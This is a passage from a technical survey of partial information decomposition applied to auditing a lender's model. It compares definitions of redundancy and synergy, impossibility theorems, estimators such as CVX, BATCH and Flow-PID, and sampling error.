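In the AND example, all approved applicants have high incomes and want small loans. Three quarters of applicants are refused. The two tables show that two thirds of the refused applicants have low incomes and two thirds want large loans, but not how incomes and loans pair up. Suppose every refused low earner wants a large loan and every refused high earner wants a small one. Income and loan size then determine each other for every applicant, so removing income loses no information and the minimum is zero. Each field's unique information is zero, redundancy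 is 0.311 bits, and synergy is 0.5 bits, the full leave-one-out score.

Williams and Beer's definition gives the same figures for AND but, unlike this one, finds redundancy in the two-bit copy. Critics cited by Liardi and colleagues say that this definition inflates redundancy by artificially correlating the sources. In the AND calculation, for example, it replaces independent fields with fields that always match.

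Lyu and colleagues avoid the minimisation by choosing a population in which income and loan size are independent among applicants who receive the same decision. For AND, their formula gives 0.082 bits of redundancy and 0.270 of synergy. The formula is easy to compute, but it can assign unique information to identical fields, which matters for audits. If two fields are identical and the decision matches them three times in four, it gives each field 0.143 bits of unique information and a synergy of −0.143 bits, although a lender could drop either field without losing any information about the decision. Liardi and colleagues criticise a measure from the same group for also assigning unique information to identical sources.

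A stricter definition, by Griffith and colleagues, counts information as redundant only if it can be determined with certainty from each source alone. Independent fields share no such information, so AND has zero redundancy and 0.189 bits of synergy.

Pointwise measures score each kind of applicant and then average the scores. For a low earner who wants a small loan, Makkeh and colleagues' measure uses the change in the probability of refusal given the statement "the income is low or the loan is small". Three kinds of applicant fit this statement and the lender refuses two of them, so the probability falls from 3/4 to 2/3 and the redundancy is log2(8/9) = −0.170 bits. A high earner who wants a large loan gets the same score, and the other two kinds of applicant get 0.415 bits each. The average is 0.123 bits.

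Finn and Lizier's measure gives 0.415 bits for each of the three refused kinds and 1 bit for the approved kind, an average of 0.561 bits. This is more than the 0.311 bits either field carries alone, so each field has −0.25 bits of unique information, and synergy rises to 0.75 bits.

| Definition of redundancy, applied to AND | Redundancy | Unique, each field | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer; Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
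| Fields independent given the decision | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| Common part (Griffith and colleagues) | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Makkeh and colleagues | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| Finn and Lizier | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The two fields carry 0.811 bits about the decision. An auditor could report 23% or 92% of this as synergy for the same model and applicants. In every row, unique information and synergy add up to the leave-one-out score of 0.5 bits.

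Synergy measures also disagree on targets other than AND. Lyu and colleagues compare nine measures on a target that is 1 whenever either of two sources is 1. The sources are never both 1, and half the time both are 0. The measured synergy ranges from 0.292 to 0.689 bits, out of a total of 1 bit.

### The March 2026 review

Liardi and colleagues' review, which counted at least 19 approaches and found no consensus, also checked 19 measures against 20 properties. All the measures match mutual information when there is a single source, and none changes when the sources are reordered or the outcomes are renamed. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure satisfies the most properties, 16, and a pointwise measure by Ince satisfies the fewest, 5.

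Few of the 19 measures suit an audit with more than two inputs. Eight do not provide a full decomposition of three or more sources, and eight others can produce negative atoms. The remaining three, which include Williams and Beer's, all violate independent identity.

The review also encoded the properties and the known theorems in an automated theorem prover, to find the largest sets of properties that one measure could have. For three or more sources, under Williams and Beer's axioms, the largest set has 18 of the 20 properties. No existing measure has that many. Someone may yet invent a better measure, or there may be conflicts that no one has discovered.

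### Three atoms of 1 bit in a 2-bit total

It is no accident that those three measures violate independent identity. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues proved in 2014 that some of these properties conflict, and Matthias and colleagues have since reduced the premises. For three or more sources, they prove that no PID can satisfy all of these conditions:

- no atom is negative;
- independent sources share no information about a target that is a copy of them (independent identity);
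- renaming the values of the sources or the target leaves every atom unchanged.

They also assume, as part of what a PID is, that the atoms add up to the mutual information for every group of sources.

In their counterexample, the sources are two independent fair bits, X1 and X2, and a third bit, X3, which is the XOR of X1 and X2. The target is the triple (X1, X2, X3). Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target carries only 2 bits of information.

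The target is the pair (X1, X2) plus a third bit that the pair determines, so it is just a relabeling of that pair. By the second and third conditions, sources 1 and 2 therefore share no information about the target. The same holds for the other two pairs of sources. If no atom can be negative, the atoms {1}{2}{3}, {1}{2}, {1}{3} and {2}{3} must all be zero.

Source 1 carries 1 bit about the target. That bit must be in the atoms at or below {1}, and only {1} and {1}{23} are left. Sources 2 and 3 determine the whole target without source 1, so the leave-one-out score of source 1 is zero. Removing source 1 would lose any information in {1}, so {1} must also be zero. The atom {1}{23} therefore holds 1 bit. By symmetry, {2}{13} and {3}{12} also hold 1 bit each. These three atoms add up to 3 bits, but the three sources together carry only 2 bits about the target.

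This target is a copy of the inputs, which can also happen in a lender's decision. If a lender offers four loan products, one for each combination of income and loan size, and its form also has a field showing whether the two match, the numbers are the same.

A measure can satisfy any two of the three conditions. With only two sources, it can satisfy all three, as Bertschinger and colleagues' measure does. Matthias and colleagues note that the theorem does not rule out a measure that meets all three on some restricted class of data.

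### Is the lattice itself at fault?

Lyu and colleagues go further, arguing from the same example that for three sources no formula, sum or otherwise, can recover the total information from the atoms. Their stated premises, independent identity and Williams and Beer's conditions on redundancy, are not enough to prove this. According to Liardi and colleagues, a redundancy measure by Kolchinsky has all these properties, yet the atoms that Möbius inversion produces from it always add up to the total, because some of them are negative. The argument also needs the premise that no atom is negative. Liardi and colleagues found the same omission in a related lemma by Lyu's group.

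In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) try to do without axioms. They consider only systems whose target is a list of components, where each group of sources either determines a component or reveals nothing about it. They label each component with the smallest groups that determine it, and set the atom for each label equal to the entropy of the components with that label.

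They then construct two systems with three target bits each. In both, source 1 holds the first bit, source 2 the second and source 3 the third, and the other two sources can reconstruct each bit by XOR. The atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are therefore 1 bit each in both systems. The total is 3 bits in one system, where the target bits are independent, and 2 bits in the other, where the third bit is the XOR of the first two. The atoms therefore cannot determine the total.

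The proof is sound given the rule for assigning atoms, but a defender of PID can reject the rule. The rule counts each component separately even when the others already determine it, so in the second system it assigns 3 bits to a 2-bit target. Matthias and colleagues would not call the result a PID, because they require the atoms to sum to the total information. The example still shows that the labels alone leave out important information about how the pieces of information in different atoms relate to one another.

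### Outputs with several parts

A second theorem from Matthias and colleagues applies even to two sources. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which says that the information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other part once the first is known. Many researchers would like redundancy to obey the same rule. The theorem shows that no PID can satisfy this target chain rule while also having non-negative atoms and invariance to renaming.

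When we add up redundancy one part of the target at a time, the total can depend on the order of the parts. Let the sources X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let the target consist of X1 and X1 XOR X2. If we start with X1, the redundancy is zero because X2 carries no information about X1. Once X1 is known, the source X1 adds no information about the XOR, so the redundancy is again zero and the total is 0 bits. If we start with the XOR, the redundancy is zero because neither source alone carries information about it. Once the XOR is known, each source determines X1, so the redundancy is 1 bit and the total is 1 bit.

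Liardi and colleagues independently prove a similar result, using Williams and Beer's axioms in place of non-negative atoms. They warn against decomposing a multi-part output one part at a time with a measure that lacks the target chain rule. For example, if a lender's model outputs both a decision and an interest rate, an auditor who uses such a measure and adds the redundancy about the decision to the redundancy about the rate given the decision may not get the redundancy about the whole output.

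### Conditioning on inputs that stay in place

Leave-one-out attribution measures what an input adds when the others are known. Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, studies PID in that situation, so his theorem is directly relevant to removal tests.

Suppose an auditor keeps source 3 and wants to decompose what sources 1 and 2 add to it. One way is to take the atoms of the full three-source PID, discard those that source 3 supplies, and regroup the rest. For someone who already has source 3, the atom {1}{23} becomes redundancy between sources 1 and 2, because adding either source is enough to obtain it. The other way is to split the population by the value of source 3, compute a two-source PID within each part and average the results. Gutknecht proves that the two methods agree exactly when redundancy obeys a source chain rule, which for three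 sources is

R({13},{23}) = I(Y;X3) + R({1},{2} | X3)

He then proves that for three or more sources, no PID can combine this rule with non-negative atoms. To restate his counterexample in terms of lending, suppose the lender gives each applicant one of two forms at random and approves exactly those who pass a credit check. On form A, field 1 records the result and field 2 is always 0. On form B, field 2 records the result and field 1 is always 1. The three sources are field 1, field 2 and the type of form.

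An auditor who doesn't know the form gets 0.311 bits from either field alone and 0.5 bits from both together. If no atom is negative, the two fields must share at least 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.5 = 0.123 bits (using unrounded values). Yet on each form one field is constant, so the fields share no information there.

If the auditor keeps the form type and removes both fields, 1 bit is lost. Under Williams and Beer's measure, if we regroup the atoms of the full PID, half of this loss is redundancy and half is synergy. If we instead split the population by form type, all of it is unique information, half a bit from each field. A report could therefore describe the same joint removal as evidence of strong interaction or of none.

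This problem doesn't arise when only one source is left out, because the rule then reduces to the ordinary chain rule of mutual information, which always holds. Given the form type, each field adds half a bit to what the other provides, under either method.

### Four ways to respond

Makkeh and colleagues' measure and Finn and Lizier's give up nonnegativity. Both obey the two chain rules but allow negative atoms, which their defenders interpret as misinformation. In the example with two forms, Makkeh and colleagues' measure gives the atoms {1}{3} and {2}{3} a value of −0.25 bits each. Matthias and colleagues accept that anyone who proposes negative atoms must explain what they mean. They also show that keeping the target chain rule requires more than accepting negative atoms. A measure that obeys this rule and does not depend on the order of the target's parts must also violate one of two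 very modest requirements: that a source with no information about the target shares none, and that two sources which each determine the target share all of it.

Dropping independent identity instead allows non-negative atoms for any number of sources, but Williams and Beer's measure then counts equal amounts of information as shared. Chicharro has argued for dropping indifference to renaming, on the grounds that the meaning of a target's parts matters. Matthias and colleagues consider indifference to renaming the hardest property to give up, since renaming outcomes should not change how uncertain anyone is about them.

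One option is to use only two sources, where Bertschinger and colleagues' measure is strongest. An auditor with many inputs can always sort them into two groups, but the obvious grouping, one input against all the rest, misses the same dependencies as leave-one-out. In doubled XOR, where each XOR input has a copy, a single input carries no information about the output alone and adds none to the other three, so its redundancy, unique information and synergy are all zero. Grouping each input with its copy reveals the synergy, but only if the auditor has already spotted the duplicates.

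Lyu and colleagues propose measures of unique information and synergy that do not use the lattice. To find the synergy of groups of size k, they construct an artificial population in which every group of k inputs keeps its real relationship with the target, but different groups are independent of one another once the target is known. They construct a second population in the same way from groups of size k − 1, and measure how much more uncertain the target is in the second than in the first. For doubled XOR, the whole bit appears at k = 2, because pairs of inputs determine the output and single inputs do not. The method therefore detects the dependency that leave-one-out misses, but does not identify the pairs. With two sources it reduces to their earlier formula, so it has the same problem with identical noisy fields. They leave open how to define redundancy for several sources.

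One option is to leave the lattice. Kolchinsky defines redundancy separately from union information, the information available from at least one source, and does not require the resulting quantities to add up to the total. Lyu and colleagues instead correct the sum for a target that consists of exactly three sources, but have no such correction for the general case. In the XOR example, they count the three linked atoms as two bits rather than three. Matthias and colleagues object that the names of the quantities then lose their meaning. Any information that income provides about a decision is either also provided by loan size or not, so redundant and unique information should add up to everything income provides.

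### Conclusions that survive a change of definition

Any conclusion based only on how much information each group of inputs carries holds under every PID whose atoms add up, because each such PID must reproduce those amounts. This covers leave-one-out scores, standalone scores, losses from joint removal and, for two sources, the difference between synergy and redundancy. In every row of the AND table, synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits, so an auditor can safely say that the model has more synergy than redundancy.

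The size of the synergy varies with the definition, but an auditor can report a range. For two sources with non-negative atoms, bounds proved by Matthias and colleagues imply that synergy is at most the smaller of the two leave-one-out scores and at least the interaction information, or zero if that is negative. For AND, this gives the earlier range of 0.189 to 0.5 bits, so every such definition finds some synergy. For the two-bit copy, the range is 0 to 1 bit, so whether there is any synergy depends on the definition chosen.

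## Computing cost and estimation error as inputs multiply

The examples so far have had a few inputs, each with two values, and known probabilities. A real application form may have twenty fields, and the auditor has only a sample of past decisions. PID is harder to use in this setting because the number of atoms and the amount of data needed to estimate them both grow much faster than the number of inputs.

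### The number of atoms

| Inputs | Removals for leave-one-out | Subsets in a full removal study | PID atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 166 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 7,828,352 |

The third column counts every subset of the inputs, including the full set and the empty set. Each new input doubles the number of subsets an auditor would have to test. Testing them all takes a lot of computation if each test means retraining a model, but ten inputs still need only 1,024 tests. By comparison, partial information decomposition already has about 2.4 trillion atoms for seven inputs and about 5.6 × 10^22 for eight.

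*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) calls the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. A computer could store the 7.8 million values for six variables, but an auditor would learn little from them. Only 63 equations constrain these values, so almost all the detail would come from the chosen definition of redundancy.

### False synergy in small samples

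A shortage of data causes trouble even with two inputs. Suppose a lender ignores the form and decides by tossing a coin, so that income and loan size carry no information about the decision. The auditor has four records, one for each combination of the two fields. The tosses can produce 16 equally likely patterns of decisions:

- In 2 patterns, all four decisions are the same, and the measured synergy is 0.
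- In 8 patterns, one applicant gets a different decision from the other three. This looks like the AND rule or a variant of it, which has 0.5 bits of synergy under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition.
- In 4 patterns, the decisions follow one field exactly, and the synergy is 0.
- In 2 patterns, the decisions follow the XOR rule or its opposite, and the synergy is 1 bit.

The synergy averages (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/16 = 0.375 bits, all of it false. Another definition of synergy would not remove this error, because synergy minus redundancy, which is the same under every definition, averages 0.219 bits.

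Estimation error falls with more records and rises with more inputs. For n binary fields and N records, when each combination of values occurs several times, a standard approximation gives a useless field a false leave-one-out score of 2^(n−1)/(2N ln 2) bits and a false standalone score of 1/(2N ln 2) bits. With ten fields and 10,000 records, these are 0.037 and 0.00007 bits. Each additional field doubles the false leave-one-out score but doesn't change the standalone one. Synergy contributes to leave-one-out scores but not to standalone scores, so the false information looks mostly like synergy.

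Leave-one-out therefore also has this problem when an auditor estimates it in bits from records. Masking largely avoids the problem because the auditor reruns the model instead of inferring its rule from past decisions.

A common check is to randomly shuffle the recorded decisions among the applicants, leaving the forms unchanged, and measure synergy again. Repeating this many times shows how much synergy appears when no relationship exists. Riedl and Rosas mention a correction of this kind for one of their synergy measures.

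Suppose the four records happen to follow the XOR rule, with two approvals and a measured synergy of 1 bit. Two approvals can be assigned to four applicants in six ways. Two of these give 1 bit of synergy and the other four give none, so a third of shuffles match the measured synergy, and the auditor has no good grounds for claiming synergy. Some analysts also subtract the shuffled average, here 0.333 bits, which leaves 0.667. If the lender decides by coin toss, this correction is right on average, because the corrected values for the 16 possible approval patterns average zero. If the lender really uses XOR, the true synergy is 1 bit, so the corrected estimate is too low. Shuffling is therefore better for testing whether a dependence exists than for correcting its estimated size, although the overcorrection shrinks as the number of records grows.

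Shuffling or using a larger sample doesn't help if the records are unrepresentative. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of models that combine several kinds of data, describes a clinical case from Choi and colleagues. An analysis that ignored missing data estimated the unique diagnostic information of a chest X-ray at 5%. Reweighting the records to account for the missing data lowered the estimate to 1.8%.

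### Solving for the atoms of two or three sources

Even with perfect data, someone has to compute the atoms. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, offered a method called CVX for two sources, based on Bertschinger and colleagues' definition. It works as follows:

1. Sort any continuous values into bins, then count records to make two tables, one of income against decision and one of loan size against decision.
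2. Set up an unknown table with a cell for every combination of income, loan size and decision.
3. Require that no cell is negative and that the cells add up to the two known tables.
4. Among all tables that meet these requirements, find the one in which the decision is most uncertain for someone who knows both fields.
5. Subtract the information in that table from the information in the real data. The difference is the synergy.

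For the AND rule, the unknown table has eight cells, but the requirements leave only one number free, the share t of applicants who have high incomes, want small loans and are refused. In reality t is 0, but it can be as high as 1/4 without changing either known table. The remaining uncertainty about the decision is 0 bits when t is 0, 0.344 bits when t is 1/8 and 0.5 bits when t is 1/4. The search stops at 1/4 because the uncertainty is highest there. At that point all high-income applicants and no others want small loans, and step 5 gives the familiar 0.5 bits of synergy.

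Larger tables have many free numbers, but the problem is still convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Liang and colleagues say CVX can handle about 100 values for each variable, or a table of a million cells.

*MaxEnt3D_Pid* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach to three sources. The software solves four such problems, one for all three sources and one for each pair, while holding fixed the table that links each source to the target. On four logic gates with known answers, its errors were around one part in a billion, and the slowest run took a millisecond. With up to 50 values per source, the slowest run took 100 seconds.

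Leave-one-out misses the information in one of the four gates. The gate's output is the XOR of three random bits U, V and W, and its sources are the pairs (U, V), (U, W) and (V, W). Any two sources reveal the output, but one alone reveals nothing, as in Rauh's secret-sharing scheme. The main program correctly finds 1 bit of synergy. Because it reports only total synergy, it would also give 1 bit for the parity of three independent inputs, where all three are necessary. Distinguishing the two cases takes additional runs of a two-source solver.

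These tiny errors come from the solver, because the tests supplied the exact probabilities. An auditor who has only records will also have sampling error.

### Images, text and other large inputs

A table of all possible images is infeasible, so Liang and colleagues built a second estimator, BATCH. It pairs every first input in a batch of records with every second input in that batch. A neural network gives each pairing a weight for each possible label. Rescaling then adjusts the weights to agree with two classifiers, each of which predicts the label from one input alone. Training moves the weights towards the population that Bertschinger and colleagues' definition requires.

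BATCH and CVX both gave the right atoms for AND, OR and XOR. They did much worse on synthetic data in which each source was a scrambled list of many numbers. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, later ran their own estimator, Flow-PID, on the same kind of data. These are the results when the label depended on a combination of the two sources' separate parts:

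| Estimator | Redundancy | Unique, both sources | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended values | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| CVX | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| BATCH | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Flow-PID | 0.12 | 0 | 0.30 |

All three estimated synergy to be the largest atom, but even the best estimate was little more than half of the intended amount. CVX also estimated 0.05 bits of synergy on three datasets designed to have none.

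Some of the gap may come from the benchmark. Its designers counted a label that depends on both separate parts as pure synergy. By that standard, AND would be pure synergy too, yet the definition these methods estimate gives AND 0.311 bits of redundancy. The designers also inferred the total of 0.56 from the accuracy of trained models. The ranking of the atoms is therefore more reliable than their sizes.

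*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* reports that a newer estimator, LSMI, matches CVX and BATCH in accuracy, runs orders of magnitude faster, and scores each record separately. Given the errors in the table, matching CVX and BATCH doesn't require much accuracy.

### Estimates from covariances

The computation becomes much easier if the variables are jointly Gaussian, that is, if they follow a bell curve extended to several dimensions. Covariances, which record how each pair of variables moves together, then determine every information quantity. In *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) used this property to study how groups of neurons share information. For two sources with 100 measurements each, their method searches over 10,000 covariances instead of a table with a cell for every combination of values. To test it, they repeatedly joined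 independent copies of a small system, which should double every atom each time. The estimates doubled as expected up to 128 measurements per variable.

Sampling still inflates the results. When two sources and a target have ten measurements each, estimating from 1,000 records adds about 0.14 bits of false information. Statisticians have a formula for this error in the total information but not in each atom. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore assume that sampling inflates the non-synergistic part by the same proportion as the total. In 100 simulated samples for each of several set-ups with ten measurements per variable, this correction brought the atoms close to their true values. They describe the method as heuristic. It shrinks synergy and total information by the same percentage, so an inflated synergy share stays inflated, which matters for audits. For recordings from mouse brains, they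 first reduced each region's activity to ten components to get reasonable estimates from the available sample.

Venkatesh and colleagues searched only among Gaussian populations and could not prove that no other population would do better. Zhao and colleagues proved this. Their faster algorithm, Thin-PID, had errors below 10^−12 on examples with known answers and ran more than ten times as fast as the earlier method when each source had over 100 measurements.

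For data that are not Gaussian, Flow-PID trains invertible neural networks to make each variable nearly Gaussian. An invertible transformation loses no information, but the fit is imperfect. With sources of 100 and 60 measurements and a target of two, Flow-PID estimated the synergy at 0.25 when the true value was 0.57, and the first source's unique information at 0.36 when the true value was 1.01.

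The Gaussian methods have limited value for detecting joint dependencies when the target is a single number, such as a credit score. In that case, redundancy equals the smaller of the two standalone scores, a result that Venkatesh and colleagues credit to Barrett. By the PID equations, synergy then equals the smaller leave-one-out score, so PID adds nothing to the scores an auditor would already have.

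The other, more serious limitation is that covariances capture only linear relationships. Under the XOR rule, income, loan size and the decision are uncorrelated in every pair, so a method that uses only their covariances estimates the total information and every atom as zero. Gaussian synergy instead arises when one input contains a signal mixed with noise and another contains the same noise, so combining them cancels the noise.

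*Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) tested this form of synergy with five inputs. Summing inputs 1 and 2 cancelled the noise in one signal, and summing inputs 3, 4 and 5 cancelled the noise in another. From samples of 1,000 records, its method estimated 3.14 nats of synergy for the correct pair (a nat is 1.44 bits), more than ten times as much as for any other pair. The correct triple also stood out, with 2.85 nats. The method identified the inputs involved, but only by checking every pair and triple. It also assigned −0.90 nats to interactions among all five inputs, which would be hard to explain to a lender.

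### Shortcuts that avoid the full decomposition

The doubled XOR example, in which each XOR input appears twice on the form, is a useful test of the shortcuts because all its leave-one-out and standalone scores are zero.

Sorting the inputs into two blocks leaves only four atoms, however many inputs there are. This suits data with a natural division, such as an image and a question about it. However, it attributes information to whole blocks rather than individual inputs, and synergy between inputs in the same block looks like unique information. In doubled XOR, only the split that puts each input with its copy reveals the synergy. The other two even splits show 1 bit of redundancy instead. An auditor could work out the structure by comparing all seven splits, but twenty inputs can be split in 524,287 ways.

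The decomposition also depends on how the auditor encodes the inputs. Liang and colleagues described the same points on a plane first by their horizontal and vertical positions, then by distance and angle. The total information stayed the same, but the redundancy between the two coordinates disappeared.

Scanning pairs means running a two-source PID on each pair of inputs while ignoring the others. It identifies the inputs involved and needs far less data than a measurement involving all of them. In doubled XOR, it finds 1 bit of synergy in each of the four pairs that determine the output, a dependency that leave-one-out misses. However, Riedl and Rosas point out that it detects only two-way synergy. For the parity of three inputs, every pair has zero synergy, whereas leave-one-out gives each input the maximum score. If the form supplied each of those three inputs twice, both methods would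 fail.

Testing every pair also makes false alarms more likely. With twenty inputs, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about nine or ten of the 190 pairs even if no input mattered. A shuffle test should therefore compare each pair's score with the highest score among all pairs in each shuffle.

Averaged interaction information is cheaper still. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, define it as

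I(X;Y) − (1/n) Σ [I(X without i;Y) + I(Xi;Y)]

where X is the full set of n inputs. Rearranging the terms shows that this is the average leave-one-out score minus the average standalone score. It is 1 bit for plain XOR and −1 bit for COPY. It is zero for doubled XOR, and also when synergy and redundancy cancel. Before averaging, each input's term shows whether its relationship with the rest is mainly synergistic or redundant, but not which of the others are its partners.

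Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, keep the two kinds of score apart. They define two averages that are the same under every definition of redundancy:

degree of redundancy = sum of standalone scores / total information

degree of vulnerability = sum of leave-one-out scores / total information

Redundancy is the average number of inputs that can each supply a given piece of information alone. Vulnerability is the average number of inputs whose individual loss would destroy that information. COPY has a redundancy of 2 and a vulnerability of 0, while XOR has a redundancy of 0 and a vulnerability of 2. Computing both measures for twenty inputs takes 41 information measurements: one for each input alone, one for each set of nineteen, and one for the full set.

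In doubled XOR, both degrees are zero although the total information is 1 bit, which reveals the hidden dependency. More generally, if no atom is negative, every atom that affects a leave-one-out or standalone score counts at least once in the two sums. If the total information is greater than both sums together, the excess must be in atoms that neither kind of score detects. This test for dependencies that leave-one-out misses takes little computation, but it does not identify the inputs involved. It can also miss a hidden dependency, because redundancy elsewhere in the system counts more than once and can raise the combined sums to the total or above it.

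Sparse data can cause the opposite error. If 1,000 applicants fill in a form with twenty yes-or-no fields at random, almost every form is unique, and it usually stays unique when one field is removed. The full form then appears to determine the decision, and nearly every leave-one-out score is close to zero, even if the lender decides by coin toss. Shuffling the decisions would reveal the error, because the shuffled data would show the same pattern.

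Gutknecht and colleagues avoid sampling error by treating a network's training set as the whole population. Their results therefore describe how the network encodes those examples, not new ones. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, redundancy about the label rose from layer to layer and vulnerability fell. In a network that compresses images of faces through a layer of 128 units, vulnerability was zero throughout. With so many units, almost every image would probably still have a distinct pattern of activity if one unit were removed, so the zero provides little information about how the network works.

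The methods have handled problems of very different sizes:

| Method | Largest problem reported | Inputs it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| CVX (Liang and colleagues) | 2 sources, about 100 values each | Both sources |
| Three-source solver (Makkeh and colleagues) | 3 sources, 50 values each | Individual sources and pairs |
| Thin-PID (Zhao and colleagues) | 2 blocks, of 1,000 and 100 measurements | Blocks only |
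| Flow-PID, true values known (Zhao and colleagues) | 2 blocks, of 100 and 60 measurements | Blocks only |
| Gaussian synergy for every group size (Lyu and colleagues) | Fewer than 15 sources in 1,000 seconds | None without a separate scan of groups |
| Gaussian total synergy (Lyu and colleagues) | 300 sources in under a second | None |
| Pair scan (Riedl and Rosas) | All pairs of attention heads, a type of internal unit, in language models | Pairs |
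| Averaged interaction information (Westphal and colleagues) | Image classifiers and the language model BERT | None |
| Shannon invariants (Gutknecht and colleagues) | Layers of an image network, including one of 128 units | None |

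## Experiments on synthetic and tabular data with known dependencies

Researchers can test a method on data whose dependencies they designed themselves. Most of the methods in these tests measure what an input adds to several different sets of other inputs, then sort the results into unique, redundant and synergistic parts without computing PID atoms.

### Leave-one-out in many contexts

Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, extended LOCO, the retraining form of leave-one-out, into a method called Hi-Fi. Hi-Fi repeats the LOCO measurement with smaller sets of other inputs, using squared prediction error as the loss. For input i and context C,

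gain(i | C) = error(C) − error(C and i)

The gain with no other inputs present is the standalone score. Hi-Fi then defines three parts:

- unique, U = the smallest gain in any context;
- redundant, R = the standalone score − the smallest gain;
- synergistic, S = the largest gain − the standalone score.

They add up to the largest gain. The gain from an input falls when another input that can replace it is present, and rises when a partner it needs is present.

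To test Hi-Fi, Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues built a target from five hidden or visible quantities:

Y = a + b + c + d1 × d2 + a little noise

The regression takes X1 through X7 as inputs, but not a or b. X1 and X2 correlate with a (0.5 and 0.3) and negatively with each other (−0.5). X3 and X4 correlate with b to the same extent but positively with each other (0.5). X5 is c, and X6 and X7 are d1 and d2, which are independent. The model can use squares and products of inputs.

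This design determines the scores that each input should get with unlimited data. If all the quantities have a variance of 1, the scores are:

| Input | Standalone | LOCO | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |
| X2 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.31 |
| X3 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| X4 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0 |
| X5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X6 and X7, each | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

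Hi-Fi's estimates followed this pattern. LOCO understated the redundant inputs X3 and X4, and the standalone score missed the synergy of X1, X2, X6 and X7. LOCO missed no synergy, since it gave X6 and X7 their full value. It did worst on X4, which appears to add almost nothing when X3 is present. Removing X3 and X4 together reduces predictive power by 0.25, more than the 0.17 sum of their LOCO scores.

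With ten inputs, each input has 512 possible contexts, and each context requires retraining. Hi-Fi therefore searches greedily, adding to the context whichever input changes the gain most and stopping when a shuffled version of that input could have changed it as much. On the datasets in the paper, a full search gave the same results. But the greedy search would fail on the parity of three inputs. Adding any one input to the context leaves the gain of the others at zero, so the search stops immediately and finds no synergy, while ordinary LOCO gives every input the maximum score.

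Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues also applied Hi-Fi to simulated detector readings from 4.75 million protons and pions, using six signals to tell the two particles apart. Velocity had a large unique part, while momentum had a small one but was synergistic with velocity. This makes physical sense because the two together determine a particle's mass. LOCO had already ranked velocity and momentum highest. Hi-Fi showed that the scattering angle and two energy readings were also informative, although velocity and momentum could largely replace them.

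*Information-theoretic quantification of high-order feature effects in classification problems* (Lazic, Barà and colleagues, 2026) adapts Hi-Fi to categorical targets by replacing the reduction in squared error with conditional mutual information. One test had six inputs and two classes. The correlation between X4 and X5 was 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, so the pair carried synergistic information. In all 100 simulated datasets, the search picked X4 and X5 as each other's partners, and the estimates were close to the true values.

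In another test, the target included a product of two inputs, and the estimated synergy was lower with 300 records than with 1,000. This is the opposite of the false synergy that appears when an auditor simply counts records in a table. The estimate was probably lower because Hi-Fi adds a partner only if that partner passes a significance test, which is harder with fewer records.

Switching from squared error to bits can also change whether there is any synergy. Suppose a target is the sum of two fair coins, each worth 0 or 1. Each coin explains half of the variance, so there is no synergy under squared error. In bits, each coin provides 0.5 and the pair provides 1.5, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues prefer variance for this reason and acknowledge that it lacks the formal rigour of information theory.

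### Synergy from interaction and synergy from correlation

In the seven-input test, X6 and X7 are synergistic because the target contains their product. X1 and X2 enter the best prediction as a simple sum, so Hi-Fi finds synergy between them only because they are correlated.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, separate the two causes with a method called DIP. It splits an input's LOCO score as follows:

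LOCO = standalone score + interaction surplus − dependence

To find the interaction surplus, DIP fits a restricted model that adds a function of this input to a function of all the others. This model can't represent any interaction between the input and the rest. The surplus is the extra variance that an unrestricted model explains, so it can't be negative. The dependence term is the remaining difference and comes from correlations between the two functions. It is positive when the inputs overlap and can be negative when their effects mask each other.

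König and colleagues illustrate this with exam points and two yes-or-no facts about each student. The scores below are for the second fact in each row, in units of variance.

| How students earn points | Students for whom both facts have the same value | Standalone | Surplus | Dependence | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for homework, 4 for long study | 75% | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 for homework, 2 for a review session | 25% | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
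| 8 for homework, long study or both | 75% | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Homework and attendance at the review session have synergy without interaction. Attending adds two points whether or not a student did the homework. But most students who attend skipped the homework, so attenders and non-attenders both average 3 points, and attendance is informative about the score only when the homework is known.

This matters when auditing a lender's model. If the model were a simple sum like this one, a given change in one field would always move the output by the same amount, whatever the value of the other field. A PID of the records could still show synergy. That synergy would be real in the data, but an auditor would be wrong to report that the model treats applicants differently depending on a combination of fields.

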